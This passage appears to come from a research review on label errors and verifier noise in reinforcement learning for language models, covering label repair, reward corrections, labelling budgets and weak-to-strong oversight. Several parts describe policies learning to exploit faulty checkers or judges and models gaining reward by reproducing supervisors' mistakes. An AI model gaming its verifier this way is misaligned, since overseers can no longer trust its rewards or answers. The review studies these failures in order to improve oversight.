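Suppose the counting problem has the wrong label 300, but the policy has learned from similar problems to add back the overlap. If 400 is the most common answer on successive passes, with three, four, four, five and six of the eight rollouts, the slope of its share is 0.0875 per pass, and 400 replaces 300 as the label. If either condition later fails, the label reverts to 300.

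Neither condition tests whether the answer is right. If 300 won every vote with a growing share, the rule would replace a correct label of 400 with it. The method therefore depends on the correctly labelled problems to make the right answer eventually win the vote. With half the labels wrong and active, more than 90% of the majority answers that met both conditions were right. Dropping either condition reduced that accuracy by about 20 points.

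The table gives average mathematics scores for Qwen3-4B-Base with 800 training problems, before and after adding the repair.

| Labels wrong | Inactive errors | Active errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 → 44.9 | 38.2 → 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 → 44.4 | 37.0 → 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 → 44.9 | 35.5 → 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 → 38.9 | 35.0 → 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 → 37.4 | 21.7 → 25.1 |

With up to half the labels wrong and inactive, the repair removed nearly all the damage. The gains with active errors follow no clear pattern, which suggests that some of them come from chance differences between runs. With 90% of labels wrong and active, the repaired run barely beat the untrained model's 24.8%, because too few labels were correct to bring the right answers into the majority.

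In mathematics, labels were still useful when half of them were wrong, because the repaired runs beat training on majority votes alone, which reached 36.9%. In other subjects, the model averaged 53.9% after repair of active errors and 57.7% after training on majority votes, so discarding the labels would have been better there. The rule also needs several passes to build up a history, so it doesn't suit a large set that the policy sees only once or twice.

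### Correcting the reward for known error rates

When errors are random, a developer can correct for them without finding each one. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives two corrections from the false positive rate f and the false negative rate n.

The backward correction reverses the effect of the errors on the average reward. A right answer earns 1 − n on average and a wrong one earns f, so subtracting f and dividing by Youden's J restores averages of 1 and 0:

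corrected reward = (reward − f) ÷ J

If a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers (f = 0.2) and rejects 10% of right ones (n = 0.1), then J = 1 − f − n = 0.7. The correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.14 and a reward of 0 to −0.29. The average corrected reward is then 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correction gets noisier as J shrinks. When J is 0.1, the two possible corrected rewards are 10 apart, so a single mistaken verdict moves the policy a long way.

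The forward correction needs only n. It weights each rollout so that the average update has the right direction, even if its size is wrong. For example, it can give every rewarded rollout a weight of n and every unrewarded one a weight of n − 1. Right answers then have an average weight of zero, and wrong answers have an average weight of −J. The update therefore makes wrong answers less likely, which makes right ones more likely because the probabilities add up to 1. The value of f affects only the speed. Cai and colleagues found that this version learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

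To estimate n during training, Gupta and Joshi sent about a tenth of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model. They report that this raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the checker had been made to reject certain formats. With real checkers, the two corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points. In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026), El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the rates from a small labelled set and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics with learned reward models. Both teams apply their corrections after GRPO has normalised the rewards. The backward correction would have no effect if applied earlier, because the normalisation would cancel it.

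These corrections assume that f and n are the same for every question, and wrong labels break that assumption. Suppose 80% of problems have correct labels and a J of 1, and the other 20% resemble the counting problem with the label 300, where J is −0.5. The average J is 0.7. Dividing every reward by 0.7 changes the average reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 1.43 on the correctly labelled problems and from −0.5 to −0.71 on the others. The correction therefore strengthens the push towards the wrong answer on the mislabelled problems, which is consistent with the failure of the forward version in Zhu and Kang's experiments on a model's own wrong answers. A separate rate for each problem would avoid this, but finding the problems where J is negative requires the true labels.

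### Adding a cheap outside check

In mathematics, a proof checker can supply some of that missing information. The system in *JURY-RL* (2026), mentioned earlier, rewards a majority answer only if Lean accepts a proof of it. Otherwise, it discards the answer and uses a fallback reward that averages zero across the group but still differs between rollouts, which keeps training from stalling.

Gupta and Joshi report that this matched training with true labels on three models. The trained models also gave more varied answers and had better pass@k. This is a little surprising, because only the majority answer is checked. In the counting problem, a correctly translated claim that the answer is 300 would have no proof, but 400 would then go untested. Wang and colleagues' experiment with correct majorities suggests a possible explanation, because the policy there also did about as well without the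 problems on which its vote was wrong.

The check needs no reference answers, but it works only on problems that software can translate faithfully into Lean. That excludes most of science, and some mistranslated answers will earn rewards.

Rule-based checkers for mathematics err mostly by rejecting right answers, which wastes correct labels. Only the rejections need a second check, and *TinyV* (2025) gives them to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. According to Gupta and Joshi, this added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer, but the study doesn't report how often the small model accepts wrong answers.

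That missing figure matters a lot. Of the two checkers compared earlier on MATH-500, the rule-based one had a J of about 0.90, and the language model accepted a third of wrong answers. If the language model rechecked the answers that the rule-based checker rejected, and their mistakes were independent, the pair would reject only 1.7% of right answers but accept 33.6% of wrong ones, and J would fall to 0.65. A second checker as good as the language model at recognising right answers would raise J only if it accepted fewer than about 9% of wrong ones.

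Developers can also use a trusted checker on some training steps and a faulty one on the rest. Gupta and Joshi describe a test of this in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, where the policy had learned to exploit the faulty checker. Where performance would otherwise have plateaued, a trusted check on every tenth step was enough to reduce the harm to a delay. Where performance would have collapsed, preventing this took a trusted check on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the text that triggered the false rewards. If experts had to supply the trusted checks, this would save at most half their work in the worst cases.

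### What each method needs in advance

| Method | What the developer needs | Errors in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues' selection | A correct label for every candidate | None |
| CARE | Experts who can label chosen problems during training | The model's wrong majority answers |
| TraPO | A random set of correct labels and several passes | The model's wrong majority answers |
| Online Label Refinement | A label for every problem, often right, and several passes | Planted wrong labels, active and inactive |
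| Backward correction | Both error rates | Random errors |
| Forward correction | The false negative rate | Random errors and rejected formats; failed on the model's own wrong answers |
| Lean check | Problems that software can translate into Lean | The model's wrong majority answers |
| Rechecking rejections | Correct labels and a small checker | A rule-based checker's real mistakes |

For a developer starting without labels, the choice is mainly between CARE and TraPO. No experiment compares them directly. Wang and colleagues included a baseline based on TraPO's setting, but it gave true labels to a random fifth of the problems and majority answers to all the rest, without selecting by trajectory. TraPO is easier to organise, though, because experts can finish their work before training starts.

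There is less evidence on what helps a developer who already has a large set of doubtful labels. Online Label Refinement has the best results, but only on errors that researchers planted in contest mathematics. Researchers have tried only one method in the table, the forward correction, on human annotators' mistakes, and it didn't reliably help in Zhu and Kang's database experiment.

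## With a fixed budget, is it better to buy more labels or better ones?

According to classification theory, if errors are random and a correct label costs twice as much as a doubtful one, the correct label is the better purchase once more than about 15% of the doubtful ones are wrong. If the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn, extra labels from the same source repeat the pattern, and only better labels help. Researchers don't appear to have compared the two purchases at equal cost in reinforcement learning, although several experiments are relevant to the choice.

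### The rule for random errors

The classical result is about two-way classification, in which every example has one of two labels. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) describes a new customs official who wants to recognise smugglers by sight. The official sees the results of thorough searches and looks for a rule based on visible features. Some results are wrong, because a search can miss hidden goods or someone can plant goods on an innocent traveller. Every traveller's result has the same chance e of being wrong.

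If the results were always right, the official could reject a rule after a single disagreement. When some results are wrong, even the right rule disagrees with those, so the official has to compare how often each rule disagrees. Suppose 10% of the results are wrong, and a bad rule misjudges 20% of travellers. The right rule disagrees with 10% of the results. The bad rule disagrees with 26%: 18% where the rule is wrong and the result is right, and 8% where the reverse is true. The errors shrink the gap between the two rules from 20 percentage points to 16.

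In general, when a share e of the labels is wrong, the errors multiply the gap by 1 − 2e. Chance variation in an observed rate falls with the square root of the number of examples, so the official needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples to tell the rules apart. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) gives the same result as an effective sample size, with D such labels worth about D(1 − 2e)² correct ones.

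The rule also gives a break-even price. A correct label is the better buy if it costs less than the following multiple of a doubtful label's price:

| Doubtful labels that are wrong | 1 − 2e | Break-even price ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 |

At a 50% error rate, the labels carry no information and the ratio is infinite. Two imperfect sources can be compared by dividing one ratio by the other. For example, cutting errors from 20% to 5% justifies paying up to 2.25 times as much per label.

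The two kinds of error can have different rates, as when searches miss many smugglers but rarely implicate innocent travellers. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), cover this case with a correction of the same form as the backward correction in the previous section. Label errors multiply part of their bound on the learner's mistakes by 1/J, where J (Youden's J) is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. That part usually shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the number needed grows as 1/J². When both error rates are e, J equals 1 − 2e, which gives the same rule as before. On one artificial dataset, their methods were more than 88% accurate with 40% of the labels wrong.

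### Why the rule is only a guide for reinforcement learning

Rad and colleagues' equation for GRPO implies a milder penalty than the classical rule, with training time growing as 1/J. At J = 0.5, training takes about twice as many steps, while under the classical rule it takes four times as many labels. The two results are compatible because steps and labels are different quantities. Rad and colleagues conclude that extra computing can compensate for imperfect rewards. This works when the errors change from one attempt to the next, but not when a wrong label is stored.

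Wrong labels also have a different effect when the answer is open-ended. In two-way classification, a wrong label is the exact opposite of the right one, so it cancels a correct label. A mathematics problem has countless wrong answers, and a wrong label that the policy never produces doesn't cancel a correct one. If these inactive labels were merely wasted, D labels with an error rate of e would be worth D(1 − e) correct ones, and the break-even ratio would be only 1.1 at an error rate of 10% and 1.7 at 40%. Yang and colleagues' model still improved with 90% of its labels wrong and inactive, whereas the same error rate in two-way classification would have trained it to give wrong answers.

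Active wrong labels are closer to the classical case because they push against the right answer. But the rule assumes errors are independent of the question, and the labels most likely to be active are the ones that repeat a natural mistake.

The rule also depends on more correct labels making a model more accurate. For Qwen models in contest mathematics, training on 8 problems worked nearly as well as training on 2,048, so the extra labels added little accuracy. A developer needs to know whether more labels would help the model before asking how many doubtful labels equal one correct label.

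### Splitting a budget between cheap and expensive labels

Mallen and Belrose did the founding study of this trade-off in scalable oversight. They set the price of a correct label at $1 and that of a "weak" label at $0.10. These prices are fictitious, because the labels they had in mind would cost far more. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, such as judging whether a proposed answer to a reading question is right.

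The weak labels came from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which the researchers had trained on 8,000 correct labels. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, by ordinary supervised learning, first on weak labels and then on correct ones. They ended each stage when performance on held-out examples stopped improving, and the budget included the labels for those examples. The table gives the best result at each budget, averaged over three tasks on which guessing would score 50%.

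| Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Weak share of labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose divide these results into three regimes. With a very small budget, the developer can't afford enough correct labels to teach the task, so it should spend all the money on weak ones. With a large budget, correct labels alone bring the model close to its best performance, and weak labels add nothing. With a budget in between, the developer should buy enough weak labels to get most of their benefit and spend the rest on correct ones.

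The last column understates how much of the money went on correct labels. With a budget of $257, the best mix had nine weak labels for each correct one, so $0.90 went on weak labels for every $1 spent on correct ones. Spending the whole budget this way buys about 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones. With a budget of $1,025, only about 4% of the money went on weak labels.

The price of weak labels mattered less than its 50-fold range might suggest. When weak labels cost $0.50 each, the best mix already included none at a budget of $1,025. Even at $0.01 each, a version of the training that encouraged confident predictions in the weak-label stage did best with no weak labels at a budget of $4,097. The researchers also tried using the correct labels on the examples the partly trained model was least sure about. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of $257 but made no difference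 at the larger budgets, and the experts would have had to wait for the first stage of training to finish.

A few examples in the prompt were a cheaper way to improve results, adding 5 points at $65. These examples could have weak labels because their accuracy hardly mattered, although the accuracy of the training labels mattered a lot.

In these experiments, the better choice changed with the budget because adding weak labels eventually stopped helping. Under the classical rule, the budget shouldn't affect the choice. If ten weak labels are more useful than one correct label, they should be more useful at every budget. The weak labels probably stopped helping because they contained a small model's mistakes, which follow patterns. A larger model can learn those patterns, and seeing more examples of them won't make it more accurate.

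### Larger models and the case for fewer labels

Mallen and Belrose also compared three models on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, using weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. Hundreds of correct labels didn't reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but they brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's knowledge. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten correct labels, the fewest that the company's training service accepted. The researchers found no budget at which weak labels were better for this model.

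If the errors in those weak labels had been random, the break-even ratio would have been about 6. Weak labels cost a tenth as much as correct ones, so the classical rule would have favoured them. The rule fails here because GPT-4o-mini needed labels only to show it what the task was, and ten correct ones were enough.

Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, since OpenAI's service and the model's earlier training may also have helped. Tan and colleagues found a similar trend in reinforcement learning. Larger models learned more from the same mathematics problems, and a formula fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters correctly predicted how quickly a 72-billion-parameter model would learn. If this trend continues, developers of the strongest models should shift further towards fewer, better labels.

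There are several reasons not to apply Mallen and Belrose's budgets directly to reasoning models. They tested models from 2024, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. The tasks had two possible answers and resembled text the models had already seen, and no model had to find a correct solution by trial and error. Mallen and Belrose warn that reinforcement learning may add difficulties such as exploration and rare rewards, and that their tasks may not resemble ones that challenge human experts. They also treated the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak model as free, although at $1 each these would have cost more than the largest budget. That is reasonable if the weak model stands in for cheap human annotators, but a developer who planned to train a cheap labelling model would have to pay for those labels.

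In reinforcement learning, the closest counterpart is Wang and colleagues' test of CARE, the method from the previous section that gives true labels to a fifth of each batch. The test can't give a break-even price because its cheap labels, the model's own majority answers, are free. For the rival selection methods, adding these free labels gave worse results than training on the labelled fifth alone. Training order may be part of the reason. In Mallen and Belrose's mixes at the middle budgets, the correct labels came after the weak ones and could undo some of the damage, whereas Wang and colleagues mixed both kinds in every batch.

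### Eight hundred problems against four thousand

Yang and colleagues' experiments on wrong labels happen to include a rough version of the choice between more labels and better ones. A developer with 800 problems, half of them labeled wrong, could add 3,200 problems of the same quality or reduce the share of wrong labels from half to a tenth. The table gives Qwen3-4B-Base's average score after each change.

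| Training set | Maths, inactive errors | Maths, active errors | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 problems, half wrong | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 4,000 problems, half wrong | 40.5% | 37.8% | 59.7% | 55.3% |
| 800 problems, a tenth wrong | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |

The smaller, cleaner set did better in every column, although it had only 720 correct labels to the larger set's 2,000. Taken at face value, this result means that a label from the cleaner set was worth at least five from the larger one.

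However, only the 4-point difference in mathematics with inactive errors is large, and even that could be partly chance, because Yang and colleagues report one score per setting, with no repeated runs. With active errors, their own method for repairing labels scored 35.4%, 41.9% and 36.8% when they set one threshold to 0.025, 0.05 and 0.075. Either the method is unusually sensitive to that threshold or scores vary by several points between runs.

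The amount of training may also have differed. The paper lists the learning rate and the number of rollouts but not the number of training steps. If training made the same number of passes over each set, the model trained on the larger set got five times as many updates and still did worse. If the number of updates was the same, that model saw each problem a fifth as often and may have needed more training.

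The result does fit the finding that Qwen models need few correct labels in mathematics. If 720 correct labels already provide most of the benefit, another 1,280 add little, while the 2,000 wrong labels that come with them can still do harm. A control run is consistent with this explanation. When Yang and colleagues trained on a random selection from the 800 half-wrong problems, the mathematics score changed from 36.1% to 38.0% with inactive errors and from 35.5% to 34.8% with active ones. Scores in other subjects were lower with the selection, by 2.2 and 13.6 points respectively, so quantity may matter more for keeping or improving abilities outside the training subject. A model that needs more correct labels, as Llama does, might also have done better with the larger set.

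### Errors that more labels can't outweigh

The classical method chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Suppose every annotator forgets to add back the overlap in problems like the counting problem from the first section, and so answers 300 instead of 400 there. The wrong rule, "subtract both sets of multiples and stop", then agrees with every label on these problems, while the correct rule agrees with none. Buying ten times as many labels from the same annotators only strengthens the evidence for the wrong rule.

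In the worst case, an adversary controls a share of the examples. Kearns and Li proved, as Angluin and Laird report, that for a very wide range of problems no method can reach a target error rate if the adversary's share is at least as large as that rate. To be right 95% of the time, a learner must have fewer than 5% of its examples corrupted in this way, however many examples it has. If the errors were random, the same learner could cope with 40%, given 25 times as many examples.

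Annotators usually make some random errors and some that they share with other annotators. More labels average out the random errors but not the shared ones. A shared error is also likely to come up during reinforcement learning, because the policy has learned from text by people who make the same error.

Changing the source of labels can help even if the new source is no more accurate on average. If one annotator who forgets the overlap labels all 1,000 counting problems, every label is wrong. If ten annotators label 100 each and only one of them has this habit, 900 labels are right. Those 900 problems call for the same method as the other 100, and according to Yang and colleagues' theory, correct labels best offset wrong ones in this situation. The labels cost the same, but finding ten people takes effort and may not be possible in a specialised field with few qualified people.

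### A second opinion or a new problem

A developer who already has labels can pay someone to check them or buy labels for new problems. If the errors are random, the break-even table also applies to this choice. A checked label costs the original price plus the price of the check, so the value of a perfect check, measured in new labels, is the table's ratio minus 1. That is about 0.6 new labels when 10% of the existing labels are wrong, 1.8 at 20% and 5.3 at 30%. If a check costs as much as a new label, it pays only when more than about 15% of the existing labels are wrong.

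Under these assumptions, a second opinion isn't worth buying if it is no better than the first. Suppose each annotator is wrong 10% of the time on two-way questions, and a third person decides when the first two disagree. This takes 2.18 opinions per label on average and leaves 2.8% of the labels wrong. By the classical rule, each opinion is then worth 0.41 of a correct label, compared with 0.64 if it were spent on a new problem. Labeling new problems is also better at an error rate of 30%.

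The calculation assumes that new problems are free and that only the answers cost money. For hard mathematics and science, somebody also has to write the problems, which favours getting more out of existing ones. Checking is also better value when the checker is more reliable than the original annotator, when the annotators share a mistake that the checker doesn't make, or when the developer can tell which labels are suspicious.

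The last of these can make a large difference. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and 80 of those are among 200 that look suspicious. By the classical rule, checking all 1,000 would be worth about 560 new labels, or 0.56 per check, while checking only the 200 would be worth about 440, or 2.2 per check.

Labels that disagree with the model's majority answer are suspicious, but checking only those misses some of the worst errors. If a label of 300 is wrong and most rollouts also end in 300, the comparison won't flag it. A developer should therefore spend part of the checking budget on a random sample, and have the checkers solve those problems without seeing the label or the model's answer.

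Yang and colleagues' scores allow a rough estimate of how many new labels one check is worth. To reduce the share of wrong labels among 800 from half to a tenth, a perfect checker would have to correct 320, which means checking about 640 chosen at random. The alternative in the table was to buy 3,200 new labels, and the model did no better with those. So at that error rate, one check would have been worth about five new labels, subject to the same doubts about chance and training steps.

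Zhu and Kang's gains from checking and correcting 600 database questions are better evidence that fixing real human errors helps, but the researchers didn't test what they would have gained by spending the same effort on new questions. Each correction needed at least one person to propose it and another to verify it, and two annotators had written each original query. A rough guess is that the work of checking 600 questions would have produced about 600 new ones of the original quality, so the fair comparison would be between 600 corrected questions and 1,200 uncorrected ones.

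### A worked budget

Suppose a developer has $680,000 for labels in a specialised subject. At the $85 an hour used earlier, a problem and its writer's answer together cost $340, and adding two independent solutions to check the answer raises the cost to $680. The developer can therefore buy 2,000 unchecked labels or 1,000 checked ones.

The 26% estimated earlier for Humanity's Last Exam is a realistic error rate for unchecked labels, because its reviewers graded the answers without solving each problem from scratch. That rate may be too high for an ordinary training set, since the organisers kept only questions that models had failed. We also guess that 5% of checked labels are still wrong.

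| | 2,000 unchecked labels | 1,000 checked labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 520 | 50 |
| Value in correct labels, if wrong ones are merely wasted | 1,480 | 950 |
| Value in correct labels, by the classical rule | 461 | 810 |
| Error rate of a policy that learns the labels' mistakes | 26% | 5% |

If the policy never produces the wrong answers, the unchecked set is the better buy. If the errors are random and counteract the correct labels, as they do in classification, the checked set is worth nearly twice as much. If the unchecked error rate were 10% instead of 26%, the classical rule would favor the unchecked set, 1,280 to 810. Under that rule, the two sets are worth the same when the unchecked error rate is about 18%.

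The last row covers errors that follow a pattern. A policy that fully learned the writers' mistakes would be wrong on about 26% of similar problems, whether it was trained on 2,000 labels or 20,000. Checking reduces this to 5% only if the checkers don't share the writers' misconceptions. If they shared half of them, at least 13% of the labels would stay wrong. A third solver with the same training wouldn't help much, so the developer would do better to look for one with a different background.

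A developer who doesn't know which row applies can find out before spending most of the budget. Having two people independently solve 100 of the unchecked problems would cost $34,000, or 5% of the budget, and would give the error rate to within about nine percentage points. More usefully, it would show whether the wrong answers are scattered or repeat a few mistakes, and whether the current policy produces them too. If the wrong answers are rare and scattered, the developer can spend the rest of the money on unchecked labels.

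Part of the budget also has to pay for a test, where the case for checked labels is stronger. Suppose a third of the test's labels are wrong, about the share of items that needed correction in Zhu and Kang's database test. If the wrong labels match neither of two models' answers, a true 5-point difference between the models shows up as about 3.4 points. If they match the answers of a model trained on the same mistakes, that model can score higher even if it is worse. A test of 300 checked problems would cost $204,000, leaving enough for 1,400 unchecked training labels or 700 checked ones.

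No reinforcement learning experiment has yet measured what the table assumes. Researchers would need to compare different mixtures of cheap and expensive labels from real annotators, with equal spending on each mixture, at several budgets. Each comparison would need the same number of updates and enough repeated runs to detect a difference of two or three points. They would also need at least one model outside the Qwen family, because Qwen's results change little with the number of mathematics problems, which makes quantity look less valuable than it may be for other models. Comparing 600 corrected database questions with 1,200 uncorrected ones would be an inexpensive first step, since BIRD already contains the additional questions and Zhu and Kang have made the corrections.

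## What does label scarcity mean for overseeing models that outperform their supervisors?

Scarce labels become a harder problem once a model outperforms its labellers, because the labellers are then wrong in most of the cases where the two disagree. Suppose 5% of the expert labels are wrong and the model's errors are unrelated to the experts'. A model that solves 60% of the problems is right in only about 7% of the cases where its answer differs from the label, while a model that solves 98% is right in about 71% of them. Training discourages the model's answer in all these cases, whether or not it is right.

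When some expert labels are wrong, a model rewarded for matching them scores higher by predicting the experts' answers than by being right. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that always gives the right answer matches 90% of them, while one that always gives the experts' answer matches all of them. No model can predict random errors, but one pretrained on human writing can often reproduce the mistakes that experts share.

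### Weak supervisors and strong students

The hopeful view is that a capable model may already know the right answers and need labels only to show it what the task is. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this by putting a small model in the place of the human supervisor:

1. They trained the small model on correct labels and measured its accuracy.
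2. The small model labelled new examples, and a larger model (the student) trained on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Another copy of the larger model trained on correct labels, to show the best accuracy it could reach (the ceiling).

Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, or 75%. A student that only matches its supervisor recovers 0%.

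The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks with two possible answers, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer is the closest of the three kinds of task to everyday oversight, and there the students recovered only about 10%.

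An extra training term that rewarded the student for confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the supervisor, greatly improved the results on the language tasks. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the performance gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Mallen and Belrose later found no benefit from a similar term with an 8-billion-parameter student, which fits Burns and colleagues' finding that their term didn't help smaller students.

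The students also copied the supervisor's mistakes, agreeing with it more often than it was right. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often peaked and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, using correct labels to decide when to stop recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than training to the end.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that copying may be a bigger problem with human supervisors, because language models learn to imitate people during pretraining, but these students had not been pretrained to imitate small models. They also note that pretraining text probably contained many of the tasks in some form, which may have made the students' knowledge unusually easy to bring out.

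### Later work on weak and missing supervision

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) applied the idea to worked solutions. A strong model trained on all of Llama2-7B's solutions reached 42.4% accuracy. Using labels to keep only the solutions with correct final answers raised this to 54.2%, while the paper's selection method reached 53.7% without labels. With the weaker Gemma-2B as supervisor, selection without labels recovered a smaller share of the benefit, 13.9 of 17.4 points.

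*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that an error-prone supervisor can still improve a student if their knowledge is complementary, meaning that each can correctly answer questions the other can't. For example, a supervisor with 70% accuracy can then raise a student's accuracy from 60% to 75%. On this account, a supervisor that fails on the same questions as the student would help much less.

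Anthropic's work dropped the supervisor altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label its own training examples by searching for the most coherent set of labels. The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or revises one at a time to raise this score:

score = α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

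The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, giving every example the same label would score very well, much like the policies that collapsed into giving one answer to every question. The rules against contradictions can be simple, for example, that two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be right. The model then trains on the finished labels.

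Training the model on its own labels worked as well as training on correct labels for judging solutions to school mathematics problems and for spotting common misconceptions. It beat training on crowdworkers' labels for judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. In the most relevant test, the model was far better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, five annotators picked out the man's post 60% of the time. The model reached about 80% after training on its own labels, the same as after training on correct ones. Using the annotators' labels as examples in its prompt didn't bring out that ability.

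Wen and colleagues also tested the method on a preference they invented, for poems that mention the sun. The model did no better than chance, because nothing in its pretraining linked the sun to a poem's quality. When they used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, the assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with professional human labels, but lower on mathematics and code, the subjects for which developers buy expert answers.

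*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. A large model can fit a small set of labels in many ways, and preferring coherent answers steers it towards those that its pretraining makes most plausible. The paper therefore describes the full process as semi-supervised, even though the search for coherence uses no labels. One worry is that a mistake common in human writing may also be coherent. The result on common misconceptions is some evidence against this, at least for a 70-billion-parameter model (an 8-billion-parameter one did somewhat worse than with correct labels). But other writers have already corrected those misconceptions, unlike an error that a whole field still shares.

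### From easy problems to hard ones

Another approach is to have experts label only the problems they can solve reliably, and hope that training on these carries over to harder ones. Burns and colleagues call this easy-to-hard generalization. It is attractive because the training labels can all be right, leaving no mistakes for the student to copy.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is encouraging but indirect. Rahman and colleagues built a test of science problems that two small models had each solved only once in 16 attempts. Training on just 8 mathematics problems until the reward levelled off raised accuracy on this test by 10.5 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 3.9 for Llama-3.2-3B. However, the training problems varied in difficulty, and the test problems were hard for small models, not for experts. Bauer and colleagues found that training on a hundred easy problems improved performance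 in spatial reasoning but worsened it in counting.

Reinforcement learning also limits this approach, because a policy learns nothing from problems it always solves. A policy that outperforms its labellers will already solve most of the problems they can label reliably. The approach therefore becomes less useful after the model overtakes the experts, even though that is when they need it most.

### Checkers that fall behind

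If experts can't label the hard problems, a developer might have another model check the answers without labels. Gupta and Joshi cite two worrying results about such checkers from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used 15 models both to solve problems and to judge each other's solutions.

In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so differences in difficulty don't explain the gap. Weak models often contradicted themselves, made arithmetic errors or never reached an answer. Strong models made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

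Suppose half of each model's answers are right and the checker accepts every right answer. Then 76% of the answers it accepts from the weak model are right, compared with 55% from the strong one. For the strong model, checking raises accuracy by only five points, from 50% to 55%, and Youden's J is 0.17.

The other result is that a checker rejected 49% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% on the easiest. This result appears to come from the study's analysis of GPT-4o, although Gupta and Joshi describe both results as if they came from one checker. Checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they rejected correct work when they couldn't solve it. In 39% of GPT-4o's false rejections on the hard problems, its reasoning contained a mistake in solving the problem.

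Using a better checker helped least on hard mathematics problems, where it mattered most. The checkers' average accuracy on right and wrong answers levelled off at around 65%, even as they became better at solving problems. Zhou and colleagues suggest that none of the checkers was good enough at these problems, since even the best solved no more than about 60% of them. Late-2026 models are far stronger, so the 65% figure is out of date. The relation between checker and solver is more likely to last, because it also held when the checkers were reasoning models.

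Nobody has directly measured whether a checker of final answers gets worse in this way as a policy improves during reinforcement learning. But Gupta and Joshi describe something similar in training on medical answers, where a judge scored each answer against a list of criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but showed no such trend with a strong one. Adding judges may not help much, because another study they cite found that the errors of nine leading models overlapped so heavily that the models were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

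### How accurate a judge has to be

The earlier finding that judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse, while those with 92% or more improved it, comes from *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). This is a different benchmark from the one of the same name described earlier. Yan, Jiang and colleagues trained a single policy, Qwen2.5-3B, with several judges in turn. The language models among them had scored 61%, 81%, 92% and 95% on the benchmark. None scored between 81% and 92%, so the accuracy below which training becomes harmful could lie anywhere in that range, or somewhere else for another policy.

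The failure at 81% is surprising. The benchmark has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so J is twice the accuracy minus 1, or 0.62. At that value, random errors by the judge should only have slowed the policy's improvement. The policy probably learned to exploit the errors, although the judge may also have been less accurate on the training problems than on the benchmark. Either way, a developer can't treat 92% as a safe level for every judge.

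More importantly, these judges could see the reference answer. When Yan and colleagues tested 12 language models without it, accuracy fell by 6 to 19 points for all but the weakest. Qwen3-32B dropped from 95.8% to 78.9%. The best of the 12 reached 80.2%, which is lower than the accuracy of a judge that had the reference and still made the policy worse. A single expert label therefore improves the verdict on every rollout for its problem, and these judges had no good substitute for it.

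### Labels for measuring the errors

Developers also need expert labels to estimate how many of their other labels are wrong. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no errors is (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for e gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate when experts find no errors in the sample. The limit is about 3% for a sample of 100 labels and 1% for 300. Finding one error among the 100 raises it to about 4.7%.

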